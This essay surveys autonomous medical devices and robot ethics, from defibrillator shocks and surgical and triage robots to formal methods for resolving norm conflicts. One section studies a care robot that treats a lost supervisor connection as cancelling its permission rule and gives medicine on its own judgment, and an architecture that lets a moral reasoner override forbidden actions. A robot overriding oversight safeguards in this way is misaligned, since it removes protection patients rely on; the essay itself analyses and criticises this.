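The Swedish post-mortem study shows that a device can shock a patient even after doctors have recorded a decision not to resuscitate. About half of the patients had a do-not-resuscitate order, and about half of those still had the shock function on an hour before death. Gerstenfeld reports that ten patients with such an order had repeated bouts of dangerous rhythms in their last day. Six of them received shocks, an average of 5.6 each. The usual definition counts a shock for a ventricular rhythm as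 "appropriate" even if the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order.

The device cannot detect that order. It receives electrical signals from the heart, and the same signals could come from a person who has collapsed at work or from one who is dying in a hospice. If a patient changes their mind, somebody has to reprogram the device. Even a do-not-resuscitate order may not settle what the patient wants, since someone who refuses chest compressions might still want to keep the implant on.

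The main failure happens long before the shock, when no one turns off the shock function of a dying patient's ICD. In *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,606 patients from a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. Staff had turned off the shock function before death in 42% of cases. The yearly figure rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, but most of the rise came before 2015. A third of the deactivations happened on the last day of life.

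Some of the remaining devices were understandably still on, because nobody can foresee a sudden death. Excluding sudden deaths and deaths of unknown cause, about half of the patients died with the shock function off. The share was 59% among cancer patients and 45% among heart failure patients. Heart failure tends to worsen and improve repeatedly, which makes it harder to tell when a patient is close to death.

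Al Jaff and colleagues found that 173 of the patients had their device replaced in the last year of life, and doctors could have used each replacement to discuss when to turn it off. Gerstenfeld writes that such conversations may not happen because the specialist who fitted the device often isn't involved in end-of-life care, the family doctor may not know about the device, and the patient may not know that it can be turned off. In the Dutch study of shocks in the last month of life, only 35% of the patients had discussed deactivation.

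Consent can also become outdated. The patients in the study by al Jaff and colleagues had lived with an active shock function for a median of 5.7 years. A more sophisticated moral program in the device would not obviously help them, because the device lacks current information about what they want. Doctors and patients rarely have to decide about deactivation in seconds, so they can settle it well before the device has to decide whether to deliver a shock.

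### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots decide less on their own than ICDs do, although they look more advanced. The usual kind copies the movements of a surgeon's hands and stops when the surgeon stops. Surgeons and engineers still use a scale of autonomy for medical robots that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017.

| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements |
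| 1: robot assistance | Guides or limits movements while the surgeon stays in control |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon selects and starts, such as a row of stitches |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes plans and carries out the one that a person selects or approves |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation without a human |

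The scale fits an ICD poorly. As at level 5, no doctor supervises the shock, but the device can take only a few actions and doesn't have to navigate the body. A surgical robot has to deal with soft tissue that stretches, bleeds and shifts, so even one stitch may require several adjustments.

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was an early demonstration that a machine could do some surgical work on its own. In 2016, its developers used it to sew together pig intestine in open surgery, and by 2022 they had moved on to keyhole surgery in live pigs. STAR generated several plans for placing the stitches, a human operator selected one, and the robot carried it out. The surgeon chose the goal and when to begin, while the robot and the operator shared the choice of action. The human was in the loop when the plan was chosen and on the loop while the robot stitched.

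A newer system, SRT-H, chooses more of the steps itself. Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described it in 2025. They trained it on recordings of people performing the part of a gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and artery that connect the organ to the body. One part of the system uses camera images to generate an instruction in ordinary language, such as which structure to grasp next. A second part turns that instruction into movements. If a grasp goes wrong, the first part can generate a correction.

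Correcting errors matters because small errors add up. If a robot completed each step correctly 98% of the time and could not recover from a mistake, it would finish a 17-step procedure only about 71% of the time. SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders without human help, though more slowly than an expert surgeon. These results are impressive but can't establish safety, because a robot that failed in 30% of operations would have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

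The gallbladders were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and there was no patient who could deteriorate. The researchers chose the procedure and when to start, while the robot chose the next step and how to perform it. The robot did not have to judge whether an operation was worthwhile, or abandon one because the patient had become unstable.

In the 2026 pig operations described earlier, surgeons teleoperated the humanoid robots throughout and chose the goal, the movements and the timing. This puts the robots at level 0, so the operations did not advance this kind of autonomy. A humanoid body may help a machine use instruments and rooms designed for people, but a robot's appearance does not indicate how much it decides.

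### Robots that find the wounded

In a disaster, medics may not know how many people need help or where they are. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a three-year contest, the Triage Challenge, for machines that could find and assess casualties. The final took place in Texas from 5 to 13 November 2026. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million prize for autonomous platforms, which DARPA awarded for the most lives saved by machines and medics working together.

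RoboScout used drones to search open ground and three four-legged robots to look inside buildings and under vehicles. Herschbach (2026), writing for the university, says the drones and robots used cameras, radar and microphones to check for injuries, blood loss and breathing trouble. The robots estimated a casualty's pulse from tiny changes in facial colour and measured breathing from chest movement. Software used these observations to assign each casualty a triage category and an evacuation priority, and showed each casualty as a coloured pin on the medics' tablets.

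TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* reports that DARPA compared the robot-assisted teams with two medics working alone. RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while the medics alone found about half. Infobae gives the same result and credits it to the technology site Ars Technica. TecnoAndroid gives the number of casualties in the simulated tornado as 54 in one place and 34 in another.

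The result is good evidence that robots can help medics search. It is weaker evidence that the robots made good triage decisions, because the assisted medics also had maps, extra sensors and people operating the machines. They may also have had a head start. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal in which the robots scanned the scene for ten minutes before the medics entered.

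RoboScout's robots were also under manual control for almost 40% of each run. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, a team earned 15 extra points if its machines operated autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario. The operators may have steered as much as they could without losing the bonus, so the 40% is not a measure of how often the robots needed help.

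The rules themselves contain value choices. The score for working with medics gave 25% to locating casualties quickly and accurately, 25% to quick and accurate initial triage, 20% to the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time, and 15% to each of two evacuation measures. In the separate tests of the machines, teams lost points for false alarms and wrong assessments. None of these measures rewarded a robot for recognising that a casualty was refusing help or was frightened of it.

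Five minutes before the end of the final, RoboScout paused treatment to review the priorities and identified three casualties with hidden internal bleeding. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* adds that they had seemed stable at first. This division of labour can help because a robot can keep reassessing the other casualties while a medic is busy with one patient.

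But the casualties were volunteers with make-up wounds. Because actors can't fake abnormal vital signs, the organisers used people on exercise bikes and endurance athletes with resting heart rates of around 40 beats per minute. Cyclists with a racing pulse have warm skin with a good blood supply, whereas severe bleeding draws blood away from the skin, which might make the pulse harder to read with a camera. Jeremy Pamplin, who runs the challenge for DARPA, says developers still need to test the models on real patients.

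Throughout the final, ground robots had to stay at least two metres away and drones at least six. The machines chose many of their own movements and proposed an order of urgency, but DARPA's rules set the goal, and medics decided whom to treat or evacuate, and when. The medics were therefore in the loop for every treatment, though a wrong pin could still send them past a dying patient. A separate DARPA programme, In the Moment, addresses how a machine should rank casualties when experts disagree.

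DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said after the final that human-machine teams had decisively outperformed the alternatives. The comparison with medics working alone supports him, but robots could not have competed alone because they were not allowed to touch anyone. Pamplin expects physical rescue to be the next step. He warns that a robot would need to know exactly what was wrong with a casualty before moving them, because a mistake could injure or kill the person.

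### A robot that decides whether to treat

Another DARPA programme, Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH), would give the machine much more authority. It targets bleeding inside the chest or abdomen, where pressure on the wound or a tourniquet can't stop it. Soldiers with such injuries may survive if they reach a surgeon quickly, but a front-line aid post may have only a medic. DARPA wants a robot that can find and stop the bleeding at the aid post.

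According to DARPA's *MASH*, teams can assume that the robot will have access to the patient's blood vessels or abdomen. A medic can position the robot, change its tools, scan the patient by hand and continue other emergency care, but is not allowed to make the surgical decisions. The system must work out where the bleeding is, decide whether to treat it and choose a treatment.

In the Triage Challenge, machines gathered information and medics decided what to do. MASH reverses these roles. The medic can describe the wound and how it happened, but the robot would decide what to do and, once the medic had connected it to a patient, when to do it. Commanders and designers would choose the general goal of saving casualties from internal bleeding.

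The decision whether to treat is the hardest to defend as purely technical. An operation could kill a casualty who might have survived the journey to a surgeon, or occupy the only robot while another casualty bleeds. DARPA has settled part of the question in advance by assuming that the system can't save patients whose injuries would kill them in less than 30 minutes, because preparing and using it takes too long.

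That limit suggests that the argument for autonomy in MASH depends more on the lack of a surgeon than on a lack of time to think. In the Stockholm trauma study discussed earlier, the median time to death from abdominal bleeding was about two hours. A remote surgeon with a reliable connection could often look at the images and approve a plan within that time. The case for an autonomous robot is stronger where no such connection exists, or where too many patients need the same surgeon.

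MASH is at an early stage. DARPA published its call for proposals in September 2025, with a budget of $32.4 million, and in October 2025 it had not decided how many teams to fund. The programme has two phases, each ending with a test of a demonstration system. Teams must start from a robot that a medical regulator has approved for some surgical use, or that is on its way to approval, but the new software needs no prior approval. They will produce only a preliminary design for the portable field version. DARPA does not allow research on human subjects in the programme.

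If such a robot reached the field, a medic beside it could presumably switch it off, which would formally place a human on the loop. But to stop the robot from closing the wrong artery, the medic would first have to recognise the mistake, which takes surgical judgement that the programme assumes the medic doesn't have.

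## How can a robot reason when its duties conflict?

A robot that decides whether to treat a patient may face a norm conflict, in which it cannot meet all its obligations at once. In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle give an example involving an ordinary painkiller.

A care robot looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and it must get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. After a bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot notices the patient's expression and offers to help find a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for pain medicine. The robot knows that the medicine is appropriate and would have no harmful side effects. It calls the supervisor repeatedly, but the wireless connection is down.

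The robot can either give the medicine, which breaks the rule about permission, or wait, which leaves the patient to suffer for no medical reason. Nobody's life is at stake, but as in many emergencies, the robot has to decide without human oversight.

### The conflict in symbols

Deontic logic is a branch of logic for reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In the derivation below, O means "it is obligatory that", ◇ means "it is physically possible that", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". P stands for "the robot has permission", S for "the patient is suffering" and A for "the robot gives the medicine".

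| Line | Symbols | In words | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬P → O¬A | Without permission, the robot must not give the medicine | Rule |
| 2 | S → OA | If the patient is suffering, the robot must give it | Rule |
| 3 | ¬P | The robot has no permission | Fact |
| 4 | S | The patient is suffering | Observation |
| 5 | O¬A | The robot must not give the medicine | Lines 1 and 3 |
| 6 | OA | The robot must give the medicine | Lines 2 and 4 |
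| 7 | ¬◇(A ∧ ¬A) | It cannot both give and not give it | Logic |

Lines 5 and 6 are not yet a logical contradiction, since people can have duties that clash. To derive a contradiction, Scheutz and Malle add a principle associated with Kant, "ought implies can", that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If having two duties also implies a duty to do both, lines 5 and 6 give O(A ∧ ¬A). By Kant's principle, it must then be possible to both give and not give the medicine, which line 7 rules out. At least one assumption must be dropped, but the logic doesn't determine which. Dropping the duty to relieve pain would restore consistency just as well as dropping the rule about permission.

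### Does a lost connection cancel the safeguard?

Scheutz and Malle suggest that the robot could use the principle "ought implies can" to resolve the conflict. Let Q stand for "the robot obtains permission".

| Symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| OQ → ◇Q | If the robot has a duty to obtain permission, it must be able to |
| ¬◇Q | It is not able to, because it cannot reach the supervisor |
| ¬OQ | So it has no duty to obtain permission |

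The robot then also drops line 1 of the original derivation, the ban on giving medicine without permission. It gives the medicine and records its reasoning to show the supervisor later.

The three-line argument is valid, but it removes only the duty to obtain permission. The ban still applies, because it requires the robot to refrain from giving the medicine, and refraining is always possible, so "ought implies can" doesn't affect it. To justify dropping the ban, the robot would need the extra premise that the ban lapses whenever permission is impossible to get.

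With that premise, the robot would not need the supervisor's approval whenever it lost its connection. That approval is there to catch a dose that the robot wrongly considers safe, such as a second opioid for a patient who is already drowsy from the first. The patient needs that protection just as much when the connection is down. Anyone who wanted the robot's opioids could also bypass the supervisor by unplugging the router.

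Giving the medicine seems right in the original case because the robot knows it is harmless, but the derivation doesn't include that fact. A better rule would. For example, it could allow the robot to give a standard dose of a listed painkiller if the pain is severe, the patient's record shows no conflicting drug and several calls have failed. Such a rule amounts to advance permission, limited to risks that a clinician has already considered.

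### From a forbidden action to an override

Scheutz and Malle had also begun to build a procedure for choosing actions into DIARC, their software architecture for robots. The robot follows a script, a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and runs these checks before each action:

1. It checks whether the action is on a list of impermissible actions, which can change with the context.
2. If so, it searches for a permissible alternative, which may mean asking its planning software for a whole new plan.
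3. If it finds none, it consults a moral reasoner, a program that judges whether leaving the action undone would be morally worse than doing it.
4. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the script fails.

The care robot would find that giving medicine without permission is on the list. It might then try another way of reaching a clinician, and it would check whether the pain justifies an override only if that failed. The action stays on the list even after an override, so the robot has to repeat the checks next time. It also records the alternatives and overrides it considered so the supervisor can review them.

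If the moral reasoner is missing or does not recommend an override, the robot does nothing. This is cautious when the patient needs a painkiller, but it could be fatal when the patient needs naloxone.

*Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different check for DIARC, in which the robot compares its plan with scenes in its memory. In the paper's example, a robot is about to bring a knife to someone in a kitchen. The closest match is an attack from behind with a baseball bat (similarity 0.4465), just ahead of a surprise bouquet of flowers (0.4285). Because the attack is immoral, the robot changes its plan so that it warns the person first. The new plan most closely matches a cook calling out while carrying a hot saucepan, so the robot goes ahead. If no change makes the plan acceptable, the program returns an error.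 The narrow gap between the bat and the flowers is worrying because a slightly different description of the scene could have let the robot approach with the knife unannounced.

Sarathy and colleagues give a worked example but report no trial, and Scheutz and Malle report no experiment with their procedure. They also don't specify how the moral reasoner should compare two wrongs, which is the hardest step.

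### Principles learned from ethicists' judgements

One way to make that comparison is to collect cases on which ethicists agree and have a program find a principle that fits them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, did this with MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers. It covers a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

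MedEthEx scores both options on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A score of +2 means the option strongly satisfies the duty, and −2 means it seriously violates the duty. The researchers trained the program on four of the 18 possible combinations of scores. In each cell below, the first number is the score for trying again and the second is the score for accepting the refusal.

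| What the patient refuses, and why | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +2 | Accept |
| Medicine that would only ease symptoms, because of a false rumour | 0 / 0 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he is convinced he has no cancer | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | −1 / +1 | Try again |
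| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0 / 0 | +2 / −2 | −1 / +1 | Try again |

The program subtracts one option's scores from the other's, then uses inductive logic programming to search for rules that fit every right answer and no wrong one. It found a principle that also covered the other 14 cases: the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or sacrifice a major benefit.

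A simpler method would multiply each duty's score by a fixed weight (n for preventing harm, b for doing good and a for autonomy) and add up the results. Anderson and colleagues reject it as too crude, and two of their cases show why. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3a > 4(n + b), while trying again with the chemotherapy requires n + b > a. No positive weights satisfy both conditions. But this result depends on the scoring scale. If a fully autonomous refusal scored +5 instead of +2, weights of n = 1, b = 1 and a = 1.5 would give the right answer in all four cases.

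Suppose a bleeding casualty in pain and panic refuses a tourniquet. Anderson and colleagues list pain and irrational fear among the reasons to doubt that a refusal is fully autonomous, so under the principle, the next step is to try again to persuade the casualty. But if the casualty refuses again, MedEthEx can only repeat its advice, because its designers excluded forced treatment. It also relies on a health worker to judge how autonomous the refusal is, which may be the hardest part of the decision.

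*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other kinds of dilemma. It starts without a fixed list of duties and builds one from an ethicist's answers. If the ethicist gives opposite answers to two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist then has to identify a relevant difference between the cases, score them on a finer scale, or correct an answer.

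Anderson and Anderson tested the resulting principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases (88%), and a majority matched on every question. One ethicist, who worked on the project, gave the same answer as GenEth every time; the other four did so 85% of the time. Because 60% of the questions came from the training cases, the test largely measured whether outside ethicists shared the judgements used to train the program.

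Treatment refusals caused the most disagreement. Anderson and Anderson, like Kochetkova, would keep machines out of decisions on which experts disagree, and they think such a sensitive subject is less suitable for autonomous systems. But a rescue robot could not always avoid the subject, since the people it finds may refuse help.

In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018), principles of this kind guide both a simulated and a real robot. The robot uses a principle to choose its own next action, which takes the method beyond giving advice. The work shows that the method can run on a physical machine, but not that patients would be better off.

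### Weighted norms

A fixed principle is harder to apply when the robot doesn't know what will happen next. In the painkiller case, the connection might return in a minute or stay down all day. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) address such uncertainty by combining norms with probabilities. They also want to avoid "normative explosion", in which a single conflict makes every action obligatory. This happens in many logical systems because anything follows from a contradiction.

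Their norms are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (2018) uses G for "now and always", F for "now or at some later time", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Each norm has a weight for its importance. The robot has a model of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and it looks for the behaviour that best satisfies the weighted norms as a whole.

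The care robot might have two norms: G¬S, the patient is never suffering, and G(A → P), the robot gives medicine only with permission. Suppose that every ten minutes of suffering costs 1 point and giving medicine without permission costs 4. Giving the medicine immediately costs 4. If the robot waits ten minutes, there is a probability p that the connection returns and the supervisor approves; otherwise it gives the medicine anyway. The expected cost of waiting is

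1 + 4(1 − p)

Waiting is therefore better if the chance of reconnecting is above 25%. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the medicine works immediately. But the lost connection no longer cancels the safeguard, because giving medicine without permission still carries a 4-point penalty.

The robot's choice depends heavily on the weights. If breaking the permission rule carried a penalty of 40 points, the robot would leave the patient in pain for six hours rather than give the medicine. In the original method, the designer had to choose these weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, propose learning them from demonstrations, by finding weights that would produce behaviour close to what the robot has observed. A robot that learned from nurses who skipped asking for permission because they were overworked might give the permission rule very little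 weight.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the original method in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task. The test showed that the calculation works, but little about how to set the weights in a hospital.

### Rules with exceptions

Clinicians may find it easier to write a rule with exceptions than to assign a number to pain. Such a rule, called defeasible, applies by default and takes the form "when A, then B, unless C". In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) use defeasible rules for a care robot whose duty to prevent harm conflicts with its duty to respect autonomy when a patient refuses medicine.

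Their rules first ask whether the medicine is critical to the patient's health. If it is, the robot gives it and calls for support within a minute, or within two hours if the need is less urgent. An asthma inhaler might be needed at once, while an antibiotic could wait. If the medicine is not critical, as with a vitamin, the robot doesn't give it and counts the refusal. After ten refusals in a row, it calls for support and resets the count.

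People can read and challenge these rules more easily than a set of weights, but programmers can still make mistakes when translating them into code. As worded, the two-hour exception covers medicines of moderate or low urgency, but the code that Townsend and colleagues print applies it only to those of low urgency, so a moderately urgent medicine would fall under the one-minute rule. The worded exception also requires the robot to wait two hours before giving the medicine, whereas the code lets it give the medicine at any point within two hours.

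A more serious moral problem is that the 2025 rules make no exception for a competent patient's considered refusal. In the first MedEthEx case, the health worker accepts a patient's religious refusal of an antibiotic even though the patient will probably die. A robot following the 2025 rules would give a critical antibiotic anyway. Designers could add an exception, but the robot would then have to judge whether a refusal qualifies, which MedEthEx leaves to a health worker.

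Townsend and colleagues don't present their rules as final. They want doctors, nurses, carers and patients to choose the priorities, but had not yet collected their views. They also report no test on a robot. In their approach, the robot carries out moral choices that people make, mostly while designing it.

### Learning reasons by trial and correction

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A robot rewarded for finishing a task may learn to ignore anyone who needs help on the way. In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) adds a separate module that works out the robot's moral obligations from defeasible rules, which are rules that can be overridden.

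In her example, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and others may have fallen into the water and will drown unless the robot rescues them. One rule gives the robot a duty not to push anyone off the bridge, and another gives it a duty to rescue anyone in the water. If the robot cannot satisfy both, it follows the rule with higher priority.

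The robot learns these rules from a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system. If the robot passes a drowning person and continues with its delivery, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the missing rule. It can learn priorities in the same way. Different parts of the software then carry out the duties. One blocks actions that would push someone off the bridge, while another learns how to perform a rescue through reinforcement learning.

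Dargasz built a simulated prototype, with a rule-based program as the moral judge. In initial tests, the robot learned obligations from the judge's feedback and acted on them. Because the judge was a program, the tests could not show how the robot would cope with inconsistent advice from real people. A medical robot would need to learn in simulation, since a correction might come too late to save a patient.

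A fixed priority can also produce disturbing results. If rescue ranks higher, the robot may push one person into the water to reach another, which Dargasz regards as arguably justifiable. But the choice should surely depend on how likely the rescue is to succeed and whether the robot can save both people. She discusses the objection that her framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A robot could estimate these by simulating outcomes, but it would still have to decide how much risk to one person is acceptable to save another.

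### Missing rules, disputed priorities and wrong facts

No method guarantees that designers have thought of every relevant exception. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a way to add exceptions later. That works well for decisions about vitamins, because someone can review a bad decision before the next dose. In an emergency, a patient may die before anyone notices that an exception is missing.

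Even complete rules would leave disagreements about priorities, which can reverse the answer when the facts stay the same. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) illustrates this with a dilemma from earlier work. Hal urgently needs insulin and could take some from Carla's house without her knowledge, but Carla is diabetic too. Badea's system gives each option +1 for each value it promotes and −1 for each value it goes against, then compares the totals for the most important group of values before considering the next. If Hal's life ranks above Carla's, he should take the insulin. If their lives rank equally, the scores for the two lives cancel out, and he should not take it because that would violate Carla's property rights.

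Changing a fact can reverse the decision again. Suppose Carla has plenty of spare insulin, so that taking some would not endanger her. Her life then no longer counts against the theft, and taking the insulin is the better choice even under the equal ranking. A robot with the right priorities could therefore make the wrong choice because it did not know how much insulin Carla had.

In the painkiller derivation, the robot likewise treats "the patient is suffering" as a fact, although it has inferred this from a face and a request. Anderson and Anderson leave the probability that a score is correct to other parts of the system. Sarathy and colleagues carry some uncertainty forward. Their robot is 95% confident that an object has a sharp edge and 80% confident in the rule that sharp objects can cut, so it is 76% confident that the object can cut. Someone still has to decide how much confidence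 is enough to act on, as doctors and manufacturers do when they set a defibrillator's threshold.

### Reasoning that may never finish

A robot may also fail to reach any decision. Scheutz and Malle encountered this possibility when they extended their procedure to forbid states as well as actions. Designers can forbid a state, such as a patient becoming dehydrated, more easily than they can list every action that might cause it. But the robot then has to work out whether its goal implies a forbidden state. If the goal doesn't imply one, the robot's search for a proof might never end, and Scheutz and Malle were unsure how best to limit it.

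Some writers argue from Alan Turing's halting problem that this is a fundamental barrier to moral machines. In 1936, Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, one could write a program D that uses it to test whether a given program stops when it receives its own code. D then runs forever if the checker's answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D receives its own code, either answer is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

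Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turn this result into a moral dilemma in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An engineer with a criminal past supplies software for a railway switch and makes the code available for inspection. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if it could ever send a train towards workers on the track. The code determines the right choice, but no algorithm can identify that choice for every program. This remains true even if the switch software always finishes quickly, because the robot has to consider infinitely many inputs.

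In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the halting problem to a drone that has learned its moral principles from data. The drone is about to strike a military base when civilians gather nearby. It starts to reconsider, but nobody can guarantee that it will finish. If it doesn't, it carries out the strike because that was its last decision. Passamonti concludes that such a machine cannot be a moral agent, since an agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation.

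This argument has little force against a well-designed medical robot. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but engineers can often prove that a particular program stops. MedEthEx needs at most 12 numerical comparisons to test whether one option is better than another. A neural network that performs a fixed number of calculations also stops, even if its decisions are hard to explain. Engineers can give any other program a time limit. Passamonti's drone attacks because its default is to continue, but its designers could have made it abort the strike when time ran out.

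The papers on undecidability also leave room for practical solutions. Englert and colleagues concede that their problem cases might be rare and artificial, and recommend that manufacturers supply computer-checkable proofs that their software meets its specification. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that a related theorem does not in general make it impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is moral. A proof that a robot is moral would still depend on a precise definition of "moral", which is hard to supply because of the disagreements over priorities.

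In an emergency, a calculation that is certain to finish may still take too long. A robot that compared every possible order of treatment for 10 casualties would have to check about 3.6 million orders, which would take about four seconds at a million per second. With 15 casualties, it would take 15 days. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) advises developers to aim for the best decision possible with limited resources instead of a perfect one. A time limit ensures that the robot does something, but its designers must choose a fallback action that suits the task. For example, a robot about to cut should stop, but one holding a bleeding vessel shut should keep holding it.

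## How can a robot foresee harm and choose in time?

A time limit ensures that a robot acts, but the robot still has to find an action that prevents harm. To do that, it needs to predict the consequences of each option. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the consequence engine, a simulator that the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built to make these predictions. It contains a model of the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

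### The consequence engine

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and repeats four steps:

1. It takes in the current position and heading of the robot and of each person.
2. For each action open to the robot, it simulates the robot taking that action while the people continue in a straight line.
3. It scores the predicted harm to each of them. In the paper's example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into a deep hole.
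4. Once it has tested every action, it applies a rule that determines which actions the controller may choose from.

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule allows the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it allows only the action least harmful to the person. In the example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Harm to robot | Harm to person | Predicted result |
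|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

The consequence engine sends the robot to the right, because a bump would harm the person least. A system that only avoided collisions would stand still or turn left.

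Only the order of the scores matters when one person is at risk, but their size also matters when there are several. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a version that adds up the harm to everyone. Using the scores above, it would treat three bumps (12) as worse than one fall (10), so it would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. Whoever picks the scores is therefore making a value choice when the robot is designed.

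The real robot updated its predictions every 0.5 seconds and looked 10 seconds ahead. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events between updates, enough to test 30 actions. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have cut that to 15 actions. Testing every sequence of two actions would have required 900 simulations, taking 15 seconds even if each looked only 10 seconds ahead. The engine therefore considers one action at a time, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a robot could choose an action that looks good now but leaves it with only bad options.

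### One rescue, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres wide. A second e-puck played the human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it would turn away from anything in its path. The first robot could save it by getting in its way, and did so in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs.

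A third e-puck then joined as a second human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved both humans three times, one of them 16 times and neither 14 times (42%). Yet Winfield (2014) writes, in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that there was clearly time to save one. In the videos, the robot started towards one human, turned towards the other and ran out of time.

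This happened because the engine starts afresh at every update. This is useful when a person doesn't walk in a straight line, since each update corrects the last prediction. But the robot also has no record of having begun a rescue, so when two people are in equal danger, a tiny change in their measured positions can reverse its choice. In the successful runs, chance differences in starting time or position had usually put one human in danger first.

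The robot also relied heavily on outside systems and information. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, the researchers told the robot where the hole was, and the simulator ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi. If a rescue robot built this way lost its connection, it would be unable to predict harm just when it most needed to act alone.

### Wavering in numbers

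Suppose a robot stands midway between two people and must travel 60 centimetres to reach either. It moves at 10 centimetres per second, so the journey takes six seconds, and both people will fall in after eight. The robot reconsiders every half second and happens to change direction each time.

| Time elapsed | Robot's position | Time needed to reach left / right | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
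| 0 s | Middle | 6 s / 6 s | 8 s |
| 0.5 s | 5 cm to the left | 5.5 s / 6.5 s | 7.5 s |
| 1 s | Middle | 6 s / 6 s | 7 s |
| 2 s | Middle | 6 s / 6 s | 6 s |
| 2.5 s | 5 cm to the left | 5.5 s / 6.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 3 s | Middle | 6 s / 6 s | 5 s |

After three seconds, the robot can no longer save anyone. For the first two seconds, it can still reach either person in time, so turning back seems harmless. At 2.5 seconds, it can reach only the person on the left, with no time to spare, so even a small measurement error can keep it from detecting the difference between the two rescues and make it turn back.

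A penalty for changing course prevents this. Suppose each rescue is worth 10 points, and measurement errors shift each score by up to 0.3 points. The errors can make one rescue look at most 0.6 points better than the other. With a one-point penalty, the robot changes course only for an apparent gain of more than one point, so these errors can't make it turn around. It reaches the first person after six seconds, with two seconds to spare.

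The switching cost also makes the robot ignore small but real improvements. If the person on the left slows down a little, so that rescuing them is worth only 9.5 points, the robot will continue left even though the other rescue is now slightly better. A higher switching cost gives more protection against noise but makes the robot slower to respond to real changes.

A commitment rule is stricter because the robot picks one person and does not reconsider until the rescue is over. If the person on the left stops safely after half a second, a committed robot keeps going left and the person on the right falls in, even though a robot free to switch could still have reached that person at seven seconds. The rule therefore needs an exception for when the original reason to act disappears. A robot with a one-point penalty for switching would turn around without such an exception, because the rescue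 on the left would now be worth nothing.

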